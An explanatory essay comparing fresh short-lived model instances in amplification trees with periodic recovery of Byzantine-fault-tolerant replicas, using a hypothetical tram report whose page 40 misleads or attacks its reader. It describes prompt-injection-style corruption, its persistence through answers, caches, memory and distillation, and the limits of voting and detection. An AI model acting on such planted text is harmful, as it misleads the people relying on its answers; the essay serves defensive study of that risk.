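# Fresh short-lived instances in amplification trees, compared with the periodic recovery of replicas

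## Amplification trees, fresh instances and the problem of spreading corruption

An amplification tree is a way of answering a question that is too big for one worker. The worker who receives the question splits it into smaller ones, gives each to another worker and composes an answer from the replies. Those workers may split their own questions in the same way. The workers can be people with a few minutes each, or runs of a language model. An *instance* is one such person or model working on one question, and it ends when it has answered. Its *context* is everything it can read while it works (instructions, question, notes and its own earlier output). A *fresh* instance has no memory of earlier runs and sees only what it receives with its question.

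Engineers of fault-tolerant computers use a method similar to replacing instances with fresh ones. They run a service on several machines and restart and repair each machine on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault, so that an intruder never controls too many of them at once. Fresh instances may limit corruption in a similar way, since an instance that lasts fifteen minutes has little time to go wrong, and any fault in the instance itself ends with the session. But instances in a tree pass answers to one another, so a bad answer can outlast the instance that wrote it.

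### HCH and iterated amplification

The tree comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano first published in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating the answer Hugh would give if he had access to that same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought it was the best available way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

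Readers of the post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh only forwards each question, the copies forward it forever and nobody does any work. One commenter, Vaniver, replied that the process should terminate if Hugh answers whatever he can and splits only the questions that are too complicated for him. To prove a conjecture, he might ask for three lemmas. The copy that receives one of them might ask for three smaller lemmas, and at some depth a copy writes down a proof. Copies then communicate up and down the tree, mostly when they start and finish.

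Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that the definition only requires the machine's answers to match what Hugh would say after consulting the machine, and that more than one set of answers might satisfy this. One of them could be a "universal answer" that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into returning the same text, even though every copy of Hugh is fresh. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when the chain of questions has no proper end, and said that someone would have to rule out a bad solution.

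Nobody can build HCH, because it requires perfect imitation and unlimited copies. cousin_it proposed a bounded version with ten levels, in which each person can ask ten questions and thinks for one day. The full tree would take about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

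Iterated amplification is the version meant for practical use. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with an expert H and a model X that at first answers at random. H answers a question Q by asking X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each reply before continuing. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the combination of H and several copies of X. A second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, so the expert doesn't have to take part in every round. X then trains on the answers that H′ and the copies of X produce together.

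In the early rounds X's replies are useless, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers, and with X's help H can then answer slightly harder questions. X learns those answers too, and the process repeats, with X always learning from a system slightly better than itself. Training a model to give directly the answers that a tree produced is called *distillation*. It can also carry corruption into the model's weights, where restarting an instance would not clear it. Each round of training uses only one level of splitting, but depth builds up over repeated rounds. If all goes well, the final X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H without going through the team's steps.

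The evidence for all this is modest. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposing algorithm per task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real questions. The experiments do show a mild form of a problem that matters for any tree. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper, because a correct answer there depends on several correct answers from below.

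### A long report with one misleading page

Christiano and colleagues give a typical example of a question with a large context, which asks for the largest risks in carrying out a hundred-page design document. H never has to see the whole document and can instead split the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts. Their longest worked example is a choice between two public transit systems. A simplified mixture of these two examples is enough to illustrate the problem of corruption.

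Suppose a city has received a hundred-page report proposing a new tram line and asks whether to build it. The root instance splits this question into three, and each instance below it splits its own question into three again. The first two rows of the table roughly follow the paper's breakdown of the transit case.

| Subquestion | Its three parts |
|---|---|
| How useful would the line be? | Whose needs it serves; how many passengers it could carry; how fast and reliable it would be |
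| What would it cost? | Construction; maintenance; disruption and other costs not in money |
| What could go wrong? | Accidents; legal obstacles; dependence on one supplier |

With a separate instance for every question, the tree has thirteen: one at the root, three in the middle, nine at the bottom.

Page 40 of the report, which deals with the tunnel, contains a passage that misleads whoever reads it. The author may have dropped a zero from the estimate, so that an honest reader concludes the tunnel costs a tenth of its real price. Or someone may have written the passage as an *attack*, an input that makes an otherwise cooperative instance stop cooperating, for example by persuading a language model that its real job is to recommend a certain contractor. *Corruption* covers both cases, since either one leaves an instance working against its task. An attack can do more damage, though, because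 it can spoil everything the reader does afterwards, while a wrong figure spoils only the answers that use it.

### Long-lived workers and fresh ones

The city could use one long-lived worker for each branch of this tree. The worker on costs would read page 40 while estimating construction, then estimate maintenance and disruption with the passage still in its context, and finally write the combined answer on cost. If the passage is an attack, a compromised worker produces all four answers.

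When each subquestion gets a fresh instance, only one instance reads page 40, and it ends after answering. The instances working on maintenance and disruption never see the page, and the instance that combines their work sees only the reply about construction, perhaps two sentences long. This reduces exposure from four answers to one, but it protects the city only if those two sentences do no harm. If the tunnel estimate is passed up the tree uncorrected, the corruption reaches three of the thirteen instances, including the root, whose answer the city acts on.

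A long-lived worker also has an advantage here. When it reads the maintenance budget on page 70, it may notice that a tunnel this cheap would not need such a budget, and go back to recheck the figure on page 40. An instance that sees only page 40 can't make that comparison.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit research group Ought, describes a scheme in which human workers each have fifteen minutes to solve a short task. A worker asked for 351 × 5019 may pose subquestions such as 300 × 5019. Each subquestion goes to a fresh worker, who sees only that question and may pose further ones, within a fixed limit on the total number of calls. Without this limit, the scheme becomes HCH.

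Even in this simple set-up, it is unclear what to do with a worker who is waiting for a reply. If her clock keeps running, the whole tree below her has to finish within her fifteen minutes, but if it stops, she gets extra time to think and the limit no longer means much. Ought leans towards stopping the clock and replacing her, so that one worker handles everything up to the first subquestion and a new one takes over each time a reply arrives. Each swap loses whatever the previous worker had in her head, which Ought considers probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes. The tree then depends entirely on the *handoff*, the passing of work through a written question, answer or summary. Ought acknowledges that a mistake at the top makes the overall answer wrong, and that a wrong reply from the middle can do the same if the people who use it are not careful.

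Language models now run in trees of roughly this kind. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps a long prompt outside the model's context, as a variable in a programming environment. The model examines the prompt by writing code and by calling itself on snippets. The method handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window. With GPT-5, it beat *compaction*, which summarises a long context to make room, by a median of 26% across the evaluated benchmarks. Those figures measure the quality of the answers and don't show whether the method is harder to mislead.

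In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), when a child instance returns, the system removes the child's context, including its intermediate reasoning, and appends only its answer to the parent's context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a stack of frames, of which the running instance can access only the top one. Each child in such a system is fresh and short-lived, but the parent's context persists through every call and grows with every reply. On the tram question, the root instance would still be running at the end, with the answers from all three branches in its context. Ought's rule of replacing the waiting worker would remove this exception but add one more handoff for every subquestion.

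Fresh instances can also share the same context. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each subquestion went to an independent copy of X, but to save time the system encoded the whole context once and reused that encoding for all the subquestions. A false fact in the context would have been available to every copy. For page 40 to reach only one instance, somebody has to divide the report as well as the question.

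Depth is another practical limit. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the work by Zhang and colleagues, notes that the original system allowed only one level of recursion by default, so a child could not call children of its own. The tram tree needs two levels. The paper also reports that deeper recursion with the models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and steep increases in running time and the amount of text generated.

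### Replicas and Byzantine faults

The other side of the comparison is the *replica*, one of several machines that each keep a copy of a service's state and carry out the same operations. A replica with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including lie. The term comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Their paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals around an enemy city who try to agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them spread confusion.

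Such a fault may not be visible. Castro and Liskov point out in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* that a broken replica can appear to behave properly, so their system recovers every replica periodically instead of waiting for an alarm. The same reasoning applies fairly well to instances. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which deals with groups of language models, defines Byzantine agents to include both those that follow the rules but get things wrong and those that an adversary controls. It assumes that the reliable agents cannot tell the two apart. Similarly, the instance that adds up the tram's costs receives a low figure for the tunnel and cannot tell whether the cause is a dropped zero or sabotage.

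Replicas also differ from the instances in a tree in that they all do the same job, so a client can compare their replies and outvote a replica that gives a false one. The nine instances at the bottom of the tram tree answer nine different questions, so their answers can't be compared this way unless the city pays for several instances per question. Restarting replicas works together with voting, but a tree of fresh instances, as HCH describes it, has no vote to go with the short lives of its instances.

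The remaining questions are whether freshness alone limits the spread of corruption, as periodic recovery does for replicas, and what its drawbacks are, given that a worker that loses a misleading passage also loses everything useful.

The literatures on amplification and fault-tolerant computing rarely cite each other. The 2018 paper on iterated amplification cites no work on fault tolerance. More recent writers on AI have begun to borrow from that field, chiefly the idea of voting. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends consensus among several peer models for critical uses, instead of securing a single model in isolation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) splits a task into model calls and has several agents vote, citing the Byzantine generals problem and work by Castro and Liskov. No published work appears to compare scheduled recovery with the short lives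 of instances in a tree in any detail, so much of the comparison has to draw on arguments from each literature separately.

*The Six Sigma Agent* also shows how much the assumed type of fault can matter. It treats a model's errors as incorrect but not adversarial, so three agents are enough to outvote one bad answer, whereas Byzantine faults would require four. That assumption may be good enough for a dropped zero that some readers catch and others miss. But if page 40 is an attack that works on the model, all the agents that read it can return the same wrong answer, whether there are three or four of them.

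## How periodic recovery protects replicated computers

Suppose the city keeps its tram budget on a file server with four replicas, and an intruder has taken over one of them. When an official asks for the tunnel estimate, three replicas return 300 million and the compromised one returns 30 million. In Castro and Liskov's system, the official's computer accepts a result once two replicas have sent it. Since only one replica is compromised, at least one of those two is healthy, so the accepted figure is right.

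In general, let f be the largest number of faulty replicas that the service should survive. The service needs at least 3f + 1 replicas, and the client (here the official's computer) accepts a result once f + 1 of them agree on it. For f = 1, the service needs four replicas. Three wouldn't be enough, even though two honest machines outvote a dishonest one, because a faulty machine may also stay silent. The service can't wait forever for an answer, so it has to proceed once three of the four have responded. The silent machine may be healthy but slow, and the faulty one may be among the three that responded, where the two honest machines can still outvote it.

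Suppose the city raises the estimate, but the new figure reaches only three of the four replicas. A later reader also gets replies from only three. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two machines, so even if one of these is faulty, the other has the new figure. With only three replicas, the groups would have two members each and might share a single machine, possibly the compromised one. Castro and Liskov give the general form in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, the longer journal version of their work. If up to f of n replicas may be faulty, each group has n − f members, and two groups may share only n − 2f machines. Up to f of those may be faulty, so n − 3f must be at least one.

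The replicas must also execute requests in the same order. One of them, the primary, numbers the requests, and the others exchange messages to confirm each number before executing the request. If the primary seems to have failed, the replicas switch to a new one. A replica takes each step only when it holds a *certificate*, a set of matching messages from f + 1 or 2f + 1 different replicas, depending on the step. The scheme relies on no certificate containing more than f messages from faulty replicas.

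### An intruder with years to work

Without recovery, the guarantee holds only if at most f replicas fail over the entire life of the service. An intruder who takes over one of the city's replicas in March and another in September controls both from then on. If both return 30 million, the official's computer will accept it.

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) had already studied an adversary of this kind in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*. It moves through a network like a virus and may infect every machine at one time or another, but only a fixed fraction of them in any one round. At the start of each round, it chooses which machines to infect and takes complete control of them. When it leaves a machine, that machine reboots with a fresh copy of its program from read-only memory and a new supply of random numbers. The model assumes that infection is no faster than recovery, because otherwise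 the virus would eventually control the whole network.

Rebooting alone does not protect a secret split among the machines, because the adversary could collect a few pieces per round until it had enough to reconstruct the secret. In outline, Ostrovsky and Yung make the pieces points on a random polynomial p, whose value at zero is the secret. The machines regularly draw another random polynomial q, with q(0) = 0, and add its values to their pieces. The secret p(0) stays the same, but old pieces can no longer be combined with new ones to reconstruct it. Every honest machine must then erase its old piece.

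All this requires the machines to exchange messages constantly. Ostrovsky and Yung say these messages cannot carry the virus, because they are constructed in a special form. Nothing guarantees the same for a free-text answer in an amplification tree.

Castro and Liskov credit Ostrovsky and Yung with the idea of tolerating more than f faults in total, provided that no more than f occur within some period. Others had applied the idea to storing secrets and to cryptographic keys, and Castro and Liskov applied it to services that perform arbitrary operations over a network that may delay or lose messages. The city's system can therefore tolerate an intruder taking over any number of its four replicas over the years, as long as the intruder never takes over two within one *window of vulnerability*.

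Ostrovsky and Yung assume that the network finds infected machines as fast as the virus infects new ones. Castro and Liskov don't make that assumption and instead recover replicas on a schedule, since a compromised replica can look healthy.

The drawback is that most recoveries will be of healthy replicas, which the procedure must not damage. If a healthy replica lost its data while an intruder controlled another, two of the city's four replicas would be faulty. A recovering replica therefore keeps its data and goes on handling requests for most of the procedure, even though the data may be corrupt.

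### One recovery, step by step

Each replica has a hardware watchdog timer that periodically interrupts the machine and hands control to the recovery monitor. This small program is stored in read-only memory, where an intruder cannot alter it. If the replica is the primary, it first signals the others to switch to a new primary, so that they don't lose time waiting for it.

The monitor saves the replica's data and its log of recent requests to disk, then reboots the machine with correct code. It can check the code on disk against a *digest*, a short fingerprint kept in read-only memory, and fetch a clean copy from the other replicas if the code doesn't match. The operators can instead keep all the code on a write-protected disk. The reboot removes any programs the intruder left running.

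The intruder may still know the secret keys that the replicas use to authenticate messages, and could use them to impersonate the repaired replica or send it false messages. The replica therefore discards the keys it shares with clients and announces new ones for the other replicas to use when sending it messages. A security chip signs the announcement and adds a counter that never decreases, so an intruder can't pass off an old announcement as a new one. From then on, the replica refuses messages authenticated with the old keys.

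Better signatures alone would not have solved this problem, because an intruder who controlled the replica could have had the chip sign false messages and kept them for later. The protocol therefore requires messages to be recent as well as authentic. When a replica changes its keys, it discards almost all messages that do not yet belong to a complete certificate. Otherwise it might slowly gather more than f messages from replicas that were faulty at different times.

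Next, the replica queries the others about their progress and uses their replies to calculate the highest request number that an uncorrupted log could contain. It deletes any log entries beyond that number. It then sends a recovery request, which the other replicas process like any other request. When they execute it, each also changes its own keys, since the intruder may have known those too. They reject a second recovery request from the same replica if it comes too soon, so that a faulty replica can't keep them busy with recoveries.

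The last step is to repair the data. The replica's files consist of small pages, grouped into larger and larger blocks, each with its own digest. Once f + 1 replicas agree on the digest of the whole, the recovering replica can work down through the blocks and compare digests with its own. It fetches only the pages that are out of date or corrupt. If the intruder changed only the tunnel estimate, the replica replaces only the page containing that figure.

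The replicas take turns, with no more than f recovering at once. In a group of four, this means one at a time.

### How long the window is

Castro and Liskov write the window of vulnerability as

Tᵥ = 2Tₖ + Tᵣ

where Tₖ is the longest time between two key changes at a healthy machine, and Tᵣ is the longest time from a replica's failure to its repair. Their protocol works as long as no more than f replicas fail within any period of length Tᵥ.

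The key changes matter because a false message can do harm after its sender has been repaired. A healthy replica may combine messages whose ages differ by up to 2Tₖ into one certificate. The limit would be Tₖ, but when the primary changes, a replica may accept a message that f + 1 others vouch for without checking its key. The repair time matters because a replica that failed shortly before this 2Tₖ period may still have been faulty during it. Adding the repair time to 2Tₖ therefore covers every faulty replica that could have contributed to the certificate.

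The operators control the key changes and how often the watchdog timer goes off. Castro and Liskov set the interval between a replica's recoveries to 4 × s × Rₙ, where Rₙ is the time a healthy replica needs to recover under normal load. The factor 4 is the number of turns needed to recover 3f + 1 replicas f at a time, and s is a safety margin that can be close to one.

The actual repair time is harder to control. An attacker can slow down a recovery by flooding the network, which lengthens the window. The replicas can time each other's recoveries and alert an administrator when one takes too long. If they share a private network, they can then stop accepting requests and use that network to finish the repair.

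### The price of frequent recovery

Castro and Liskov tested recovery on a file system with four replicas, each on a 600 MHz Pentium III machine. The workload imitated software development by copying, reading and compiling a large set of source files. Keys changed every 15 seconds.

| | Small file system | Large file system | Small file system, fast reboot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the file system | 205 MB | 1 GB | 205 MB |
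| Assumed reboot time | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 second |
| Longest recovery | 43 seconds | 144 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Time between recoveries of a replica | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Window of vulnerability | 4 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Slowdown caused by recovery | 16% | 2% | 27% |

The windows follow from the formula. If an intruder takes over a replica just after one recovery ends, the replica stays faulty until the next recovery ends, which is 3.5 minutes later in the first column. Adding twice 15 seconds gives a window of four minutes.

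In the small file system, rebooting took most of the recovery time, and checking and fetching data took only 9 seconds. In the large one, checking and fetching took 107 seconds. A service with more data to preserve therefore needs a longer window, unless it has a quicker way to check the data. Castro and Liskov suggest keeping regular backups on a write-protected disk, so that a recovering replica has to check only the pages changed since the last backup. A fresh instance in an amplification tree has no such data to restore, so it avoids this delay but also loses the benefits of having the data.

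The slowdowns are small considering how often the replicas restarted. In the configuration with the most frequent recoveries, one of the four replicas began a recovery every 15 seconds. But the percentages are relative to the same replicated system without recovery. Replication also slowed the system, which even without recovery took 15% to 24% longer than the ordinary Linux file server on the same workload.

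The figures are also partly simulated. Software stood in for the watchdog timer, the security chip and the read-only memory, and the replicas imitated a reboot by sleeping for 1 or 30 seconds. The tests are good evidence that the overhead of frequent recovery is acceptable, but they don't measure how well recovery protects against a real intruder, which depends on whether the protocol's assumptions are true.

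### When the protection fails

Periodic recovery assumes that every replica has some hardware the intruder cannot tamper with. An intruder who could slow the watchdog timer or rewrite the recovery monitor could put off its removal indefinitely. Castro and Liskov consider the assumption reasonable as long as the attacker has no physical access to the machines. Where the assumption fails, administrators have to carry out the recoveries themselves.

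The protocol also needs a limit on how fast replicas fail. If an intruder can break into two of the city's replicas within four minutes, a four-minute window does not help. Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2006), in *Proactive Resilience through Architectural Hybridization*, argue that no system can guarantee such a limit without assumptions about timing, because it may always run long enough for more replicas to fail than it can tolerate. In such a system, a compromised replica could delay its own recovery by slowing down its clock. Castro and Liskov accept that some assumption about time is unavoidable, since a faulty replica can discard its data and the others need time to restore that data.

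The replicas' failures must not be strongly correlated either. If all four run the same software with the same security hole, an intruder who can break into one can probably break into the rest just as easily. Restarting them does not help much, because the hole is still there afterward. Castro and Liskov recommend making the replicas different, with separate administrators, locations, operating systems or implementations of the service. (This is hard to imitate in a tree, because copies of one language model share their weights.) Recovery still helps identical replicas by clearing faults that build up over time, such as memory leaks, and by stopping attacks that need longer than the window to succeed. The operators could also scramble the software differently at each restart, so that the intruder has to start again within a limited time.

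Recovery does not protect against false data from an authorised user. If an official with permission to edit the budget enters 30 million for the tunnel, all four replicas will store that figure, and a recovering replica will restore it. Castro and Liskov's protocol can limit the damage by restricting who may change what, but it does not check whether an authorised change is true.

### Recovery on suspicion

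A strict schedule also lets a compromised replica flood the network with junk until its next recovery is due. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, let the other replicas bring that recovery forward. A replica can report either a suspicion or definite evidence that another is faulty. The system recovers a machine once f + 1 replicas have reported it, where f is the maximum number of faulty replicas. At least one of these reports must come from a healthy replica, so an intruder cannot force recoveries on its own.

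If f + 1 replicas have definite evidence that a machine is faulty, the system starts recovering it at once, because the machine already counts among the f faulty ones the system can tolerate. If some of those f + 1 replicas only suspect a fault, the machine may be healthy but overloaded. Taking it out of service immediately could leave too few working replicas, so the system waits for a time slot reserved for such cases.

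Sousa and colleagues keep the periodic recoveries as well, because perfect detection of Byzantine faults is impossible. They expect to detect viruses and worms, which usually make little effort to hide. But a dormant fault causes no misbehavior for the other replicas to report, so only a scheduled recovery will remove it.

This arrangement needs more machines and more time. In *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues aim to keep the service available while k replicas are recovering and f others are faulty. For a service like the city's file server, this takes 3f + 2k + 1 replicas, which is six when f and k are both one. With only four, if one replica were rebooting and an intruder had silenced another, the remaining two would be too few to agree on the order of requests, and the service would pause until the reboot finished.

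The reserved slots also lengthen the schedule. If six replicas recover one at a time and each takes two minutes, a purely periodic system could recover them all in 12 minutes. Reserving an equal amount of time for suspected replicas doubles this to 24 minutes. An intruder who avoids suspicion can therefore keep a replica for twice as long, although one who arouses it is removed sooner.

More recent work tries to time recovery using evidence of an intrusion. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) presents a system called TOLERANCE and compares it with systems that never recover their machines or recover them at fixed intervals. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), feedback control lets a system respond promptly to an intrusion instead of waiting for a time-out. This advantage depends on the intrusion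 leaving signs that a detector can pick up.

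## What ends with an instance and what survives it

The instance that reads page 40 of the tram report ends once it has answered. By then, the misleading passage may have corrupted the instance's context, the messages it sent, and shared stores such as notes, caches and files. Further training could then spread the corruption to the model's weights. Discarding the instance clears only its context.

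### Four places for corruption

The context holds the passage and everything the instance concluded from it. All of this disappears when the instance returns its answer, even if nobody suspected a problem.

An instance's answer survives in its parent's context after the instance ends, and from there the false price of 30 million for the tunnel can spread up to the root. Questions can also pass on the error. If an instance with the false figure asks what it would cost to maintain a 30-million tunnel, an uncorrupted child will answer honestly but give a figure that is far too low.

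Shared stores are meant to outlast the instances that use them. Ought suggests caching, which means saving every worker's response and reusing it whenever the same question comes up. This saves work, but a corrupted answer about the tunnel would then return every time someone asked the question, without anyone reading page 40 again. Changes outside the tree, such as an order sent to a contractor, also outlast the instances, because a restart doesn't undo them.

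In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often corruption carries over from one session to the next through stored state. They gave an AI agent (a language model that can use tools) a memory and a file workspace, and sent it a request containing planted material. They then ended the session, discarded the conversation and kept only the stored state. When they started a new session with a harmless request, the planted material still had its intended effect 41.9% of the time on average, across five models and a benchmark of 486 cases.

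For that to happen, the agent had to store the material, the later session had to load it, and the model had to act on it. Material always reached the new session if it was stored where the system loads it by default, but only about half the time if the agent had to look it up. Anyone who relies on fresh instances should therefore be especially careful about what each one reads automatically. Filters didn't help much, since the best of four open-source attack detectors flagged 15% of the planted material when it first arrived and 36% when it reappeared.

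False facts took effect far more often (74%) than planted preferences (7%), so for the city a false tunnel price in the notes may be more dangerous than a planted recommendation for a contractor. But *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In a test with a sample of ten, planted preferences and instructions always persisted to the tenth turn, while the model consistently corrected planted facts. Xie and colleagues tested the same model and found that preferences worked in at most 11% of cases and false facts in 19% to 63%, depending on the domain. The results may differ because a model can correct facts it knows from training, but not the price of a tunnel it has never heard of. The difference may also be due to chance, since the sample was so small.

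Rewriting a memory store does not necessarily remove contamination from it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory laundering" for stored material that a summary has transformed and that later calls reuse. In the city's notes, a summary could drop the wording of page 40 but keep the false figure. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists poisoned memory among the main risks of agents that remember, but cautions that the research does not establish that the problem is equally common across deployed systems.

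An instance cannot change the weights just by reading a page, but if it gives a false answer, distillation can train that answer into them. The answer then becomes part of the *starting state*, the weights and fixed instructions from which every fresh instance begins.

### Matching the parts

Recovering a replica also involves dealing with programs, data and messages that an intruder may have left behind. The table pairs each protection with its nearest counterpart in a tree, though the pairings are a matter of interpretation.

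| Periodic recovery of replicas | Fresh instances in a tree | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A watchdog timer forces a restart | The call ends when the instance answers or reaches its limit | Good |
| Read-only memory holds what the replica needs to restart correctly | Weights and instructions stay fixed during the run | Good, if they were sound to begin with |
| The replica checks its data against other replicas | One parent writes the question, and nobody checks it | Poor |
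| Replicas refuse messages that use old keys | A corrupted answer stays in the parent's context | None |
| The client waits for f + 1 matching replies | The parent accepts a single answer | None, unless the designer adds a vote |

The program that runs the model can end each call as reliably as a watchdog restarts a replica, provided it sets a fixed limit that nothing the instance writes can extend. If instances decided when they had finished, a compromised one could keep going. With a fixed limit, the tree may even do better than the replicas, because an instance may exist for only a few seconds. Rodrigues and Liskov point out in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Long-Lived Systems* that nobody monitors a replica between restarts, so it can run in a corrupted state for several minutes.

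The starting state is also easy to protect during a run. Castro and Liskov's scheme requires a small read-only monitor. They note that earlier schemes assumed the entire program was in read-only memory, which they considered less likely to hold in practice. A tree can meet this stronger assumption because running a model does not change its weights.

Rodrigues and Liskov consider an attacker with physical access who swaps the disk from which a replica reloads its program, so that every restart reinstalls the attacker's version. They propose that each machine record a fingerprint of the code it started with. An outside manager regularly asks for the fingerprint and removes any machine that returns a wrong one. The same check would detect a swapped file of model weights, but not weights that training had corrupted before anyone took the fingerprint.

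The comparison is weaker for data. A recovering replica can check its data against several other replicas, but a fresh instance gets its question and any attached notes or excerpts from one parent, and it has no memory of its own to check them against. If the parent has been misled, the child starts from a false premise, even though nothing is wrong with the child itself.

Amplification trees have no direct equivalent to refusing old messages. Replicas can discard messages from before a key change because the senders can send them again. A parent in a tree needs answers from instances that no longer exist, so it cannot refuse an answer because the sender has ended. Ought describes a partial substitute in which every question has its own page of notes and answers, which workers continue to improve after the first reply. When an answer changes, the system passes the change up to the parent's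 page and marks that page as stale, so that another worker revises it. In the tram tree, this could remove the false estimate from the cost total, but only after someone had found the mistake, whereas a key change works even if nobody has detected a problem.

A vote is possible in a tree, but harder than among replicas. Castro and Liskov require replicas to start in the same state and to be deterministic, so that the same operation on the same data always gives the same result. Healthy replicas therefore return identical replies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to language models, whose output varies from run to run. This is fair for exact matching, but a rule that allows some tolerance could still work for numbers. If two sound instances estimated the tunnel at 300 million and 310 million,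 the rule could count these as agreement. If the answers are pages of reasoning, another instance may have to judge whether they agree, and that instance could itself be corrupted.

The survey also argues that agents go wrong gradually, so the detection that classical systems assume does not work for them. But periodic recovery does not seem to share that assumption, since it exists because detection is unreliable.

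Varying output also complicates repair. The usual remedy for a failed task is to run it again, but *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that an agent's second run will differ from its first and may repeat actions in the outside world. The city could order the same ground survey twice. The paper proposes giving a fresh agent a record of what the failed one did, so that it can continue from there. This is still only a proposal, and it could spread corruption, since the fresh agent would read anything harmful in the record.

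### A thousand steps

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much short lives alone can help. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, each of them one action or one piece of reasoning. Each step has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the instance that performs it, independently of the others. A corrupted instance stays corrupted until it ends, and every new instance starts clean.

The probability that an instance is still clean after k steps is 0.999ᵏ. If its *lifetime*, the number of steps it works before the system discards it, is L, the average share of corrupted steps is

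1 − (0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999ᴸ) / L

Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the instance that performs it, and the corruption lasts until that instance ends. If one instance performs all 1,000 steps of a job, it is corrupted for about 37% of them on average. If a fresh, uncorrupted instance takes over every ten steps, the average is about 0.55%. The chance of at least one corruption somewhere in the job is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, however the steps are divided.

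| | One worker for 1,000 steps | 100 instances for 10 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one corruption | 63% | 63% |
| Average number of corrupted instances | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Average number of corrupted steps | 368 | 5.5 |

Fresh instances reduce the extent of corruption by a factor of 67 and leave the chance of it unchanged. Brandão and Bessani, in *On the Reliability and Availability of Systems Tolerant to Stealth Intrusion*, separate two similar quantities for replicated computers. Reliability is the probability that a system never fails during its mission, and availability is the probability that it is working at a randomly chosen moment. If any corrupted step counts as a failure, shorter lives raise availability in the example from 63% to more than 99%, while reliability stays at 37%. (The numbers 63 and 37 turn up for both only because the job has 1,000 steps with a risk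 of 1 in 1,000 each.)

Which of these matters depends on the job. If the 1,000 steps answer 100 separate letters from residents, a long-lived worker spoils about 37 letters on average and fresh instances spoil about one. If the steps all feed into one recommendation about the tram, and a single bad part ruins it, the recommendation is wrong 63% of the time under either arrangement. Ought raises the same concern about trees, because a scheme that makes more calls is more likely to have one fail, so reliability has to grow along with capability.

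Confining corruption to one part of the task becomes useful when other instances can outvote a bad answer. Suppose three instances work on each ten-step part and the majority answer wins. At least two of the three are corrupted about 0.03% of the time, so the chance of this happening in at least one of the 100 parts is 2.9%. Three long-lived workers that vote once at the end do worse than a single worker, because by then at least two of them are corrupted 69% of the time.

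Brandão and Bessani find the same effect in groups of machines without recovery. They consider a group of four machines that can tolerate one intrusion, with an attacker working on all four at once. Over the average time it takes to break into one machine, the group has a 14% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for a single machine. The group is more reliable than a single machine only on missions shorter than about a quarter of that time. They conclude that replication and recovery together can achieve improvements that neither achieves alone. In the example, an instance takes 1,000 steps on average to become corrupted, so a vote every ten steps is well within the useful range. The 2.9% depends on the three instances failing independently, which is unlikely if they are copies of one model reading the same misleading page.

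Short lives also make checking more efficient. If a checker can recognise corrupted work, the city can discard it and try again. A clean result then takes about 1,010 steps on average when the work is split into ten-step parts, compared with about 2,720 for a single long-lived worker, because each attempt at all 1,000 steps has the same 63% chance of failing. Without a vote or a check, using fresh instances does not protect an answer that depends on every part.

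### Corruption by time and corruption by exposure

The example assumes that an instance is no more likely to go wrong at its thousandth step than at its first, so replacing it cannot make the next step safer. In ordinary software, whether a restart helps depends on the type of fault. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* (Bao, Sun and Trivedi, 2005) proves that, in its model, the failure rate settles at a constant level if there are no resource leaks, such as memory that a program takes and never releases. If leaks accumulate, the rate rises, and a restart brings it back down.

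Freshness would help much more if instances aged like software with a memory leak, because short lives would then prevent most corruption as well as limit its extent. Suppose the chance of corruption at each step rises steadily from almost nothing at an instance's first step to 0.2% at its thousandth. A single long-lived worker would again become corrupted about 63% of the time, but the chance of any corruption among 100 instances of ten steps each would be about 1.1%.

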